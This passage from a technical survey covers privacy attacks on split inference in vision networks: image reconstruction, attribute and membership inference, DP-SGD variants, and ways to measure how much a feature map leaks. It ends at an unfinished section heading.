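Ten blocks on the device gave hardly more protection than three. The attack also needs little data. At block 16, cutting the number of pairs from 4,096 to 128 lowered the PSNR only to 19.01 decibels and the share classified correctly to 27.7%. So limiting each user to a few thousand queries would not stop the attack.

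It is harder to judge how much the flow-matching stage adds. At block 16, the alignment stage alone reached 20.36 decibels, but only 4.4% of its blurry images were classified correctly. Adding the flow-matching stage raised accuracy to 36.8% and left the PSNR almost unchanged. Some of this gain may come from real content that the blur had hidden. But the features at block 16 feed ResNet-50's final classification almost directly, so a sharp picture of a different dog of the same breed would also count as correct. The network that scored the images was also of the same type as the network under attack.

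Perera and colleagues argue that a single starting point misrepresents what the features leave open, because many images share the same features. Their method, published in November 2026, works as follows:

1. Record the feature maps of 68,410 ImageNet photographs at 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Train a network to predict each photograph's latent from its features by squared error, which gives the average latent μ.
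3. Train another network to predict how the true latents scatter around μ. It predicts a Gaussian distribution and includes the correlations between nearby positions, because if the exact course of an edge is uncertain, the values along it shift together.
4. Train the velocity network, initialised from Stable Diffusion 2.1, to move random draws from this Gaussian to the true latents. The network also receives the features at every position.
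5. For a victim's feature map, draw a starting latent, move it in small steps with 20 evaluations of the velocity network, and decode.

Each new draw gives a different image for the same features. Perera and colleagues tested five networks, including ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier. They report scores for each network but do not compare split depths. The table below shows the ConvNeXt results alongside those from versions of the earlier method that they retrained. LPIPS uses a trained network to measure how different two images look, and lower is better. The "same label" column shows how often CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave the rebuilt image and the original the same label.

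| Method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Same label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, alignment only | 21.79 | 0.431 | 45.1% | 61.0% |
| Ren and colleagues, both stages | 21.86 | 0.201 | 77.5% | 72.4% |
| Perera and colleagues | 20.78 | 0.171 | 80.6% | 74.5% |

The method with the best-looking images has the lowest PSNR. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, picking one of the two gives twice the expected squared error of answering grey, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. When Perera and colleagues ran their method for a single step, it returned roughly the average of the plausible images, with a PSNR of 21.87 and an LPIPS of 0.421. Running the remaining steps made the image look much more like the original but made its pixels less accurate on average.

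Both design choices helped. Starting from ordinary noise worsened the LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.197, and withholding the features from the velocity network's input worsened it to 0.212. Training took 56 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with 103 hours for the method of Ren and colleagues in the same setting.

### Recovered detail and invented detail

A generative attack returns a sharp face whether or not the feature map determined the face. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that such an image contains detail that had to be generated. An assessor who judges by sharpness will therefore overstate the leak, and may mistake a generated scar or house number for one recovered from the feature map.

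*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) deals with the same problem in medical scanners. It splits an image into the part that the measurements determine and the part that they cannot detect, and maps the errors in each. The same split applies to feature maps. Suppose a layer keeps only the average of each 2 × 2 block of pixels. A block with the values 90, 110, 90 and 110 then gives the same feature as a flat block of 100, so a generator may draw either fine stripes or smooth skin.

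Sending the rebuilt image through the device's layers and comparing the feature maps can expose a reconstruction that contradicts the features. Both blocks in the example pass this check, however. A close match is only weak evidence that the detail is real, because invented detail usually lies in the component that the layers discard.

Image similarity scores are not much better. *Hallucination Score* (2025), on models that sharpen low-resolution photographs, reports that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS often miss invented content that people notice. Perera and colleagues' images from heavily compressed ConvNeXt features illustrate the risk, because they were much more realistic but much less accurate than the blurry alignment-only images from intact features. Their PSNR was 16.78 decibels against 21.79, and their FID, which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs (lower is more realistic),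 was 10.28 against 63.58.

Better tests check specific facts against the true image. *VHA* (2026) automates this for sharpened photographs. A vision-language model writes questions and answers from the original and from the sharpened image, then tries each set on the other image. Facts that appear only in the original count as missing or altered, and facts only in the sharpened image count as unsupported additions.

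The most important thing a rebuilt face can reveal is usually the person's identity. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a rebuilt face as a success if a face recognition network scores it as similar enough to the true face. The comparison must use a different network from the one the attacker inverted, because an image could otherwise pass by reproducing quirks of the attacked network that no person or other system would recognise. The paper uses two such networks and sets each one's threshold so that it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. Some strangers pass at that threshold, so an assessor should also compare each rebuilt face with photographs of other people and report both match rates.

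Text is easier to score because it is either right or wrong, and a generator has no basis for guessing a random code. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tests whether an attacker can read access codes from the features of vision-language models, using codes that were not in the decoder's training data. The attack recovered 42 and 46 of 48 codes exactly from two models that feed image patches to the language model without a separate vision network. It recovered none from the models with a vision network, although it located the text nearly every time. A generator working from features like these could easily draw sharp characters that are in the right place but all wrong.

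Any score also needs a baseline, because a generator can get much of an image right without a feature map. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, rebuild scanned pages from the lists of numbers that document search engines store. They compare each result with what the same generator draws when it receives no features, and with the most similar page in its training set. For one search engine, the rebuilt pages contained 47% of the words on the originals. When used as search queries, they ranked the true page first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. For a second search engine, the attack often identified the document but did not reliably recover its text. The true page came first 70.2% of the time, but the rebuilt pages contained fewer of the right words than the most similar training pages did.

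A leakage score can look alarming without a baseline. Ren and colleagues also measure leakage by using a language model to score the similarity between written descriptions of the original and rebuilt images, and their attack scores 0.902 at block 16 of ResNet-50. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.860 there, although none of its images were classified correctly and only 3% showed the same main object. Most of the 0.902 therefore reflects how similar any two descriptions are.

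An assessor who has the true images can combine these tests:

1. Choose test images that the generator is unlikely to have seen, and include details that it cannot guess, such as random codes, unfamiliar faces or a mark placed on a scan.
2. Rebuild each image from its own feature map, from another image's feature map and from none.
3. Score identity, text and other specific facts against the true image in all three cases, using networks that played no part in the attack.
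4. Count as leaked only what the correct feature map adds to the other two.

The attacker has no true image to compare with, but can generate many images from the same feature map. Details that change between them are invented, while those that stay the same may come from the features or may be what the generator produces by default, like the green grass that Dosovitskiy and Brox got from greyscale edges. Generating a few images without a feature map helps to separate these two cases. The same caution applies when a guard views the scene behind an alert, as Perera and colleagues propose, because the image could show a convincing face that matches nobody in the room.

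## Inferring attributes and training membership from feature maps

An attacker can learn private facts from a feature map without reconstructing the image. In attribute inference, the attacker predicts an attribute the network does not report, such as a person's race when the network classifies only gender. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether an image was in the training set. Both attacks need only a small classifier trained on feature maps, and they can succeed at layers where reconstruction fails.

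### Predicting what the network does not report

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, describe an attacker who has a victim's feature map and can send other images through the device's layers:

1. Collect images with a known attribute, such as faces labelled by race. They need not come from the same dataset as the victim's image.
2. Send each image through the device's layers and record its feature map.
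3. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from the feature map.
4. Apply the classifier to the victim's feature map.

They tried this on the last hidden layer of several networks, the layer most specialised for each network's own task. The attacker's labelled set was half the size of the training set. The last two columns compare the attack with always guessing the most common value.

| Data | Network's task and accuracy | Attribute attacked | Most common value | Attack |
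|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 faces | Gender, 90.4% | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| 74,000 photographs of 500 people | Gender, 98.8% | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| 73,000 photographs of places | Indoors or outdoors, 91.4% | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| 60,000 heads cropped from photographs | Identity, 77.3% | Whether two heads came from the same photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |
| 55,000 patients' records | Raised mortality risk, 84.3% | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

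The identity result is the most worrying. The network was trained only to tell men from women, and the hidden layer had only 64 numbers, yet the attacker identified the right person out of 500 a third of the time. Knowing the person's gender would roughly double the chance of a lucky guess, to about 3%, so the features contained far more than gender. The layer was also fully connected, the kind from which He and colleagues found images hardest to rebuild.

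A network trained for a simple task also learns to distinguish things that the task doesn't require, which Song and Shmatikov call overlearning. Leaving an attribute out of the training data did not prevent overlearning. They trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and used their features to infer race on a test set with four races. The accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as for the network trained on faces of all races.

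They found that the lower layers of a gender classifier and a race classifier learn very similar features, and do so early in training. They conjecture that this happens because varied training data forces a network to learn general features. In line with this, a gender classifier trained on images of 500 people moved further from its random starting weights than one trained on the same number of images of 50 people.

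The obvious response is censoring, which means training the device's layers to hide a chosen attribute. Song and Shmatikov's results with it are mixed, though they conclude that it fails. When they trained the layers against a simulated attacker, identity inference fell only from 33.7% to 30.2%. A method that limits the information in the features did much better on the photographs of places, where it cut scene inference from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by 1.6 points. On the cropped heads, however, the same method cut the main task's accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6% and still left the attack at 82.0%. For both methods, the developer must also name the attribute in advance and have training images that show it.

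### The least-privilege theorem

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that, under fairly mild conditions, features cannot serve a task without also revealing some other attribute that an attacker could infer. The name comes from the computer security rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its job.

The task's label reveals some things by itself. In the face dataset they used, the label "attractive" is correlated with gender, so a service that receives only that label already learns something about gender. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and do not count it against the features. Write Y for the label, Z for the features and S for any other attribute. The features satisfy the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every S,

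Pr[best guess of S from Z and Y is right] / Pr[best guess of S from Y alone is right] ≤ 2^γ.

They measure usefulness on the same scale, as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the features improve the accuracy of the best guess of the label. Suppose half the faces in a dataset are smiling and the features allow smiles to be predicted with 90% accuracy. The improvement is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the usefulness is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85. By the theorem, usefulness can never exceed γ, so no limit below a factor of 1.8 can hold for all attributes at once.

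The proof uses a quantity called maximal leakage, the most that Z can improve anyone's guess about anything:

log₂ Σ_z max_x Pr(z | x).

The label is one of the things an attacker could guess from Z, so usefulness cannot exceed maximal leakage. Knowing the label could reduce the leakage only by ruling out some images, and it rules out none because the theorem assumes that every image has some chance of carrying every label.

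That assumption is reasonable for labels people disagree on, such as "smiling" or "attractive". It fails when the image fully determines the label. The device can then compute the label and send only that, which leaks nothing extra but requires running the whole network on the device. The theorem also assumes finite sets of images and labels, which digital images satisfy.

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be of no practical interest. Stadler and colleagues reach maximal leakage with an artificial attribute, roughly the exact identity of the image, divided into equally likely pieces. Improving a guess about it by a factor of 1.8 might mean going from one chance in a million to 1.8 in a million. For ordinary networks, the leakage that the theorem guarantees is also far below the actual leakage. If a network uses no randomness, its maximal leakage is the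 logarithm of the number of different feature maps it can produce, which is far more than 0.85. The theorem matters mostly to someone who plans to shrink or randomise the features until they contain only the information needed for the task.

The experiments give a better idea of the practical risk than the theorem does. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photographs with labels for 12 yes-or-no attributes. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on each attribute, then used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to infer the other attributes from the network's features. The attacker had about 2,600 labelled photographs. For every task, the features improved the guess of at least one other attribute by more than they improved the guess of the task's own label. Features trained for "smiling", for instance, helped to predict whether the person was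 white. The theorem does not imply this result, because it does not guarantee that the leaking attribute will be among twelve everyday ones. The result is easier to get for some tasks, though, because a classifier can improve little on guessing when most faces share one label.

The result held at the first and second convolutional layers and at the last layer. Lower layers leaked slightly more, but Stadler and colleagues did not consider the differences significant. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, another leaked more in its place.

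### How training marks its own records

Membership inference works because a network responds a little differently to its training images than to new ones. The training loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps changing the features even after the network classifies every training image correctly. In a network that separates cats from dogs, for example, training keeps pulling the features of the training cats together and pushing them away from those of the dogs. The features of new cats move with them only as far as the new cats resemble the training cats.

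Suppose the features of cat images from the training set are about 1 unit from their common centre, and those of new cat images are about 3 units from it. An attacker who guesses "member" for any cat image within 2 units will usually be right. Early layers show less of this difference because they respond to edges and colours, which all photographs have. Deeper layers respond to patterns specific to the task and can fit the training images more closely.

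The attacker doesn't know the real distances for members and non-members, and so has to learn them from a network whose training set is known. Meng and colleagues use a stand-in, usually called a shadow model:

1. Take a public dataset and split it in two.
2. Train a network with the target's architecture on one part only.
3. Run both parts through this network and record every layer's feature maps, labelled "member" or "non-member".
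4. For each layer, train a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart.

To test an image, the attacker obtains its feature map from the target network and applies that layer's classifier to it. A customer of an embedding service can do this with any image they already have.

This attack can fail because the stand-in's channels need not match the target's. Swapping two channels of a network, along with the weights applied to them, doesn't change its output. A filter that responds to whiskers may therefore be channel 5 in the target and channel 40 in the stand-in, and a classifier trained on the stand-in will use the wrong channel. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, traced the mismatch mainly to different random starting weights. Different training data, batch order and dropout had no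 noticeable effect. Attacks on hidden layers improved strongly when they reordered the stand-in's channels to match the target's, which takes little computing but requires the target's weights. Developers who fine-tune a public model are therefore more exposed, because an attacker can start the stand-in from the same weights.

### Membership by depth, and training that favours the deep layers

In their February 2026 paper, Meng and colleagues report that attack accuracy rises with depth on all four datasets they tried. They also propose a version of DP-SGD, called LM-DP-SGD, that gives deeper layers more protection. It keeps DP-SGD's noise and its limit on the length of each record's gradient, but changes how much of that length each layer gets. Record i's gradient for layer l becomes

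Cᵢ · w_l · (unit vector in the direction of that layer's gradient), with Σ w_l² = 1,

where Cᵢ is the length of the record's clipped gradient. A smaller weight w_l makes the record's contribution to that layer smaller, so the same noise hides it better.

The method sets each layer's weight by multiplying the layer's typical share of the gradient by its attacker's error rate raised to a power r, then rescaling. Suppose a shallow and a deep layer both start with a weight of 0.71, and their attackers are wrong 40% and 27% of the time. With r = 3, the multipliers are 0.064 and 0.020, and the rescaled weights are 0.96 for the shallow layer and 0.29 for the deep one.

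The table gives attack accuracy in percent at the shallowest and deepest convolutional layers tested. Guessing gets 50%.

| Data and network | Layer | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | LM-DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 6 layers | 1 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| | 2 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 layers | 1 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| | 8 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 52.5 |
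| | 17 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Celebrity faces, VGG-16 | 1 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| | 13 | 72.4 | 68.5 | 65.6 |

Compared with DP-SGD, LM-DP-SGD lowered attack accuracy at the most exposed layer by 1.7 to 2.9 points and raised it at the shallowest layer by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Test accuracy stayed within two points of that of the best competing method. On CIFAR-10, raising r from 1 to 5 moved more of the risk to the shallow layer and lowered test accuracy.

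These gains lie below the bound that ordinary DP-SGD already sets for every hidden layer. At ε = 8, the setting for three of the four datasets, that bound is so loose that it allows an attacker who starts from even odds to be right up to 99.97% of the time. The attacks that Meng and colleagues measured succeed far less often. Their method redistributes this measured risk among the layers without strengthening the formal guarantee.

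The formal guarantee may be weaker because the privacy proof has a gap. The starting weights are averages over the gradients of the private batch, but the proof treats them as using none of the privacy budget. In a batch of 500 records whose gradients all point the same way and are split evenly between two layers, both weights are 0.71. Adding a record with an enormous gradient, all of it in the first layer, moves the weights to nearly 1 and 0, because the average uses that gradient's length before clipping. The contribution of each of the other 500 records then shifts by about 0.77 times the clipping limit C, for a total of about 380C, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change of C. This calculation uses the algorithm as Meng and colleagues printed it. It is a worst case, but differential privacy has to hold in the worst case. A simple fix is to choose the weights from public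 data alone or to allocate part of the privacy budget to them.

The measured accuracies also need careful interpretation. The method estimates risk by testing each layer's attacker on the same feature maps used to train it, which inflates the attacker's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary training are exactly 100 minus the error rates from this procedure on a stand-in network trained on ImageNet photographs. They therefore seem to describe how well the attackers fitted the stand-in, and may be poor evidence about a network trained on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the datasets is also odd, because networks usually overfit CIFAR-100 far more than handwritten digits, yet the reported attacks are more accurate on the digits. The trend with depth is plausible and has support elsewhere, but its size in this study is uncertain.

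### Whether hidden layers add anything to the output

A feature map reveals at least as much about membership as the output that the later layers compute from it. Researchers disagree about whether it reveals more.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained attack models on records whose membership in the training set they already knew. Against a version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, the attack was 72.9% accurate using the third-to-last layer, 74.1% using the second-to-last and 74.6% using the output. Combining the three layers also gave 74.6%. They concluded that the output already contains whatever membership information the hidden layers do.

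Gradients did add information, because training pushes the gradient of the loss on each training record towards zero. With millions of weights, this leaves a trace that doesn't show in the network's output. Here are the results for five networks, in percent.

| Network and data | Output only | Hidden layers | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
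| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Fully connected, hospital records | 63.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Fully connected, shopping records | 67.6 | 67.6 | 73.4 |

The layer-by-layer comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. AlexNet was 99% accurate on its training images and 44% on new ones, so the gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the network is right, would score 77.5%, better than any of the trained attackers. The DenseNet row is more convincing because the gap attack would score only 59% there. The size of the gain from gradients is unclear, though, since Nasr and colleagues give the output-only accuracy for DenseNet as 54.5% in their introduction and 67.7% in their results.

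A feature map alone doesn't provide gradients, but a server in split inference that also knows the image's label can compute the gradients of its own layers' weights. Among the layers that Nasr and colleagues compared, the last layer's gradients leaked the most about training membership.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, gave a theoretical reason to expect little from the hidden layers. They assume that training produces weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−total training loss / T), where T measures how random the training is. To decide whether a record z was in the training set, the best attacker compares how likely θ is with z and without it. The losses of all the other records appear in both cases and cancel. What remains is the score

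(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T,

where ℓ(θ, z) is the network's loss on z and τ(z) is the typical loss on z of networks that never saw it. A loss of 0.1 is suspicious for a difficult image on which such networks usually have a loss of 2, and unremarkable for an easy one. The weights and hidden layers matter only through the loss, so under this assumption an attacker who knows the loss and τ(z) gains nothing from looking inside.

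In their own experiments on a simple classifier separating trucks from boats, an attack using the weights did better than a threshold on the loss. With 400 images, the attack using the weights was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the loss threshold was the same for every image and so ignored differences in τ(z).

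The theorem depends on the assumed distribution of the weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that this distribution suits a special training method with shrinking steps and carefully chosen added noise, whereas ordinary training takes large, discrete steps. From a model of ordinary training, they derived an optimal membership score that includes the loss and four other terms. These terms depend on the record's gradient and the curvature of the loss around the final weights, and they reflect how far the weights would shift if the record were removed. An attack that uses them beat earlier attacks in simple settings. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the loss is roughly quadratic near the final weights and that removing one record barely changes the loss's curvature.

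Suri and colleagues therefore show that weights can help, but not that feature maps can. Cretu and colleagues, who address feature maps directly, argue that earlier attacks on hidden layers looked useless partly because the stand-in models were misaligned. On CIFAR-10, re-aligning them raised the share of members that a white-box attack caught by 4.5%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. That attack combined feature maps with gradients and outputs, so the gain from feature maps alone is still unclear. They also concluded that models released without their final classification layer are more exposed than researchers had believed, since an attacker there has only feature maps. The older view persists in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), which leaves out white-box attacks partly on the grounds that the loss is nearly enough.

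There is little evidence that feature maps add much for an attacker who already sees exact scores. They matter more when only the output is protected, because that protection hides or alters the scores. A server that runs the later layers computes the original probabilities, and with them the loss, before a defence such as MemGuard perturbs the probabilities. If Sablayrolles and colleagues are right that the loss is all an attacker needs to infer membership, the feature map gives the server enough to do so.

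### Choosing how deep to cut

A deeper split point makes the submitted image harder to rebuild but makes it easier to detect which records were in the training set. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues rebuilt images almost perfectly from the first convolution, but the images rebuilt from the sixth were hardly recognisable. On the same dataset, the accuracy of Meng and colleagues' membership attack rose by 13.5 points between the first convolution and the eighth. Given the doubts about that figure, the smaller rise that Nasr and colleagues found over AlexNet's last three layers may be a more reliable estimate of the size of the effect. A designer who judges split points only by the rebuilt images will therefore tend to choose a layer that leaks more about the training set.

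How much this matters depends on who receives the feature maps. If the company that trained the network also runs the server, it already has the training records, so the feature maps it receives put only the customer's image at risk. A hospital that trains on its patients' scans and rents another company's server has to protect both the people in the training data and the people whose images it processes, as does a firm that sells embeddings from a deep layer. If the developer trained the network only on public images, membership rarely needs protecting.

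The two risks also have separate remedies, so a designer doesn't have to choose a split depth that compromises between them. Private training can protect the training records, with some loss of accuracy, and the designer can then choose the split point to protect the person submitting an image. Neither step does much against attribute inference. Stadler and colleagues found about the same leakage at every depth they tried, and private training protects only the people in the training set.

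## Measuring how much a feature map reveals

A designer choosing between split points needs to measure how much each feature map reveals. One way is to run an attack and score the result, but this gives only a lower limit, since a better attack might recover more. The other is to calculate a quantity from the network without attacking it. Some of these quantities give an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve, which no experiment can do, but they rest on assumptions that ordinary networks don't meet.

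### Pixel scores and human judgement

PSNR and SSIM need only the original image and its reconstruction, and most papers report them, which allows rough comparisons. But they are poor guides to what a person would recognise. Darkening a photograph of a face by 50 grey levels everywhere gives a mean squared error of 2,500 and a PSNR of 14 decibels, yet anyone who knows the person would still recognise the face. He and colleagues got about the same PSNR when they rebuilt images from the sixth convolution of their CIFAR-10 network, and those images were hardly recognisable.

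The background can distort the score in either direction. Suppose a face fills a tenth of the picture. If an attack rebuilds the face exactly but gets every other pixel wrong by 60 grey levels, the PSNR is 13 decibels, which looks safe. If only the face is wrong by 60 grey levels, the PSNR is 22.6 decibels, which looks like a serious leak. *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising actions in privacy-filtered video, therefore computes PSNR and SSIM only inside the region that matters. For images that are mostly black background, *LightSplit* adds scores with the background masked out, because correctly rebuilt black pixels can hide a failed attack.

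LPIPS depends less on exact pixel alignment, but it still agrees only moderately with people. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) found this in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, which compared five common scores with human judgement. They took 14 classifiers for each of five image collections, rebuilt images from each classifier's gradients, and had five people judge every result. For everyday objects, the judges named the class. For faces and dog breeds, they said whether the rebuilt image and the original showed the same person or breed. A majority vote decided whether an image was recognisable.

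Sun and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by how often people recognised the images, and again by each score. Kendall's τ is the share of classifier pairs that are in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no overall agreement. The table gives the absolute value of τ.

| Images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
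|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Dog breeds | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-100, SSIM ranked about 65% of the pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance. FID, which scores whole sets of images, gave almost no information about the faces.

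Sun and colleagues propose SemSim as a replacement. They train a network on the human answers to place recognisable reconstructions closer to the original than unrecognisable ones, and use the distance as the score. SemSim came first on all five collections, each time after training only on the other four. A simpler substitute, the success rate of an ordinary classifier at labelling the reconstructions, did nearly as well on CIFAR-100. Its ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the human ranking when the classifier had 82% accuracy, but only 0.50 when the classifier had 65% accuracy.

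With 14 classifiers, Kendall's τ varies by about 0.2 through chance alone, so the differences between PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS mean little. The images were also reconstructed from gradients, not feature maps, and the smooth blur typical of a deep layer may mislead people differently. The finding that the usual scores are unreliable is still convincing because it holds across five datasets and, on CIFAR-100, three further attacks.

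Of these measures, human judgement comes closest to capturing the harm of a stranger seeing the picture, but it is slow and expensive, and it misses information that only software can extract. For example, Song and Shmatikov's attack identified people from 64 numbers without producing a picture that a person could judge.

### Measuring identity directly

When the concern is that someone could identify the person, a face recognition network can score how closely the rebuilt face matches the real one. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) reports this similarity separately from PSNR and SSIM because image quality doesn't show whether the person can still be identified.

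The choice of images matters as much as the choice of network. *Conditional Imaging* compares identities only for rebuilt images in which software can find a face, which favours the attacker. If the software finds a face in 10% of the images and matches 90% of those correctly, the attack has identified 9% of the people, and a report should give all three figures. *PrivHAR-Bench* counts the faces that software can no longer find, and treats this as a stricter test than low similarity. This does set a higher bar for the defence, but a detector built for clear photographs may miss a blurred face that a retrained one would find.

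*DiffMI* (2025), which attacks face recognition systems, counts a Type I match when the rebuilt face matches the photograph under attack and a Type II match when it matches other photographs of the same person. Type II is the better measure of identification, because a reconstruction can match its source photograph through lighting, pose or background without capturing much of the face.

*Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026), a study of eye tracking with lensless cameras, shows the same problem. Attackers identified people from three outputs of one model 38.1%, 62.1% and 72.6% of the time. The identification rate did not fall steadily as the data became smaller or more compressed, and the paper concludes that "Low dimension alone is not a privacy mechanism". But the study had no independent recording sessions, so some of this success may come from recognising the recording rather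 than the person. Testing on photographs taken on another day would show how much.

### How an average hides one user

Suppose an attack rebuilds 99 users' images with an SSIM of 0.10 and one user's with 0.95. The average is 0.11, well below the recognisability threshold of 0.3, yet one user has no protection. That user could plausibly be someone with unusual images, since a defence tuned on typical images may fail on theirs.

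Gao, Dun and colleagues (2020) argue in *Privacy for Rescue* against mutual information, which some defences use as their measure of success, because it is an average over a whole dataset, while a user who sends one photograph needs to know how well that photograph is protected. They also showed that even the average can mislead. They cut AlexNet after its fourth convolution and applied a published defence that adds noise to the feature map. The estimated mutual information fell by 66.48%, but an attacker who trained a new classifier on the noisy maps could still tell whether a photograph contained a person with 77.0% accuracy, only 3.79 percentage points lower than without the noise.

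Their own measure, the Privacy Index, is the share of the attacker's advantage over guessing that the defence removes:

(accuracy without defence − accuracy with defence) / (accuracy without defence − accuracy of guessing).

Here the index is 3.79 / (80.79 − 50), or 0.12, which describes the result far better than "66% less information". Gao and colleagues present the index as a measure for the individual user, but they calculate it from accuracy over a whole test set, so it is also an average. An assessor has to look at the scores for each image to find the user in the example above.

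### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a noisy observation depends on the quantity behind it. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) applied it to split inference, and Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, developed the theory. The device sends z = f(x) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every entry. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in f(x) changes as each pixel changes. The Fisher information is the matrix

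I(x) = JᵀJ / σ².

An attacker is unbiased if, for every possible image, their errors average out to zero over the noise. For an image of d pixels, the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, implies that an unbiased attacker's mean squared error per pixel is at least

d / trace(I(x)),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Maeng and colleagues call trace(I(x))/d the diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL, so the bound is 1/dFIL.

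Suppose a device sends 2x plus noise with σ = 0.5, where x is a single pixel between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is 2, the Fisher information is 4/0.25 = 16, and the mean squared error is at least 1/16. This means a PSNR of at most about 12 dB, or a typical error of at least a quarter of the pixel's range. An attacker who halves the received value reaches this limit exactly, because this also halves the noise, to σ = 0.25.

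The bound applies to the error averaged over pixels, so the attacker's error on parts of an image can fall below it. If a second pixel has a gain of 1, its information is 4, and the bound for the pair is 2/(16 + 4) = 0.1. The attacker's actual errors are 1/16 for the first pixel and 1/4 for the second. Their average of 0.156 respects the bound, but the error for the first pixel, which has the higher gain, is below 0.1. Similarly, an attacker could reconstruct a face sharply while a vague background keeps the average error high.

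Still, dFIL takes little computation and varies from image to image, so a designer can look for the most exposed images before deployment. Maeng and colleagues first replace the network's ReLU and max pooling with smooth equivalents, because the derivation requires the output to change smoothly with the input.

### Where the Fisher bound fails

The bound guarantees a nonzero error only if the device actually adds noise. In the one-pixel example, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the guaranteed error from 1/16 to 1/1,600. At σ = 0 it is zero, because anyone who receives exactly 2x can halve it to get x. Ordinary split inference adds no noise, so it has no such guarantee. An analyst can still put an assumed σ into the formula and use the result to rank layers, but the calculated error is guaranteed only if the device adds that much noise.

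Attackers also don't have to be unbiased. Suppose pixel values cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker knows this. Always answering 0.5, without looking at the feature map, gives a mean squared error of 0.01, less than a sixth of the supposed minimum of 1/16. This attacker is biased, answering too low for bright pixels and too high for dark ones, but is closer on average. Every attack with an image prior works partly like this, including a search with a smoothness penalty. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) found the same for training images rebuilt from noisy gradients, where an attack using a generative model got below an error limit derived for attackers with no knowledge of the data.

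Maeng and colleagues repair the bound with the van Trees inequality, which holds for every attacker, biased or not. Averaged over all images,

mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + prior information),

where the prior information measures how much the distribution of images alone tells an attacker about each pixel. For a Gaussian pixel it is 1 over the variance, here 1/0.01 = 100. The bound becomes 1/(16 + 100) = 0.0086, or 20.6 decibels. The feature map therefore improves the attacker's error only from 0.0100 to 0.0086, and this small gain is what the feature map really leaks.

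The prior information of real photographs has no formula, so Maeng and colleagues estimate it from samples after adding noise to the images. On CIFAR-10, with added noise of standard deviation 0.25, a trained decoder reconstructed images with less error than the original bound allows, but not less than the repaired bound allows. With noise of 0.01, the repaired bound failed too. They suspect that real images occupy such a thin region of the space of possible images that the estimate breaks down there. They recommend treating the bound as a guideline when the prior comes from data. The bound also covers only squared error averaged over images.

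### Entropy bounds from 2025 and 2026

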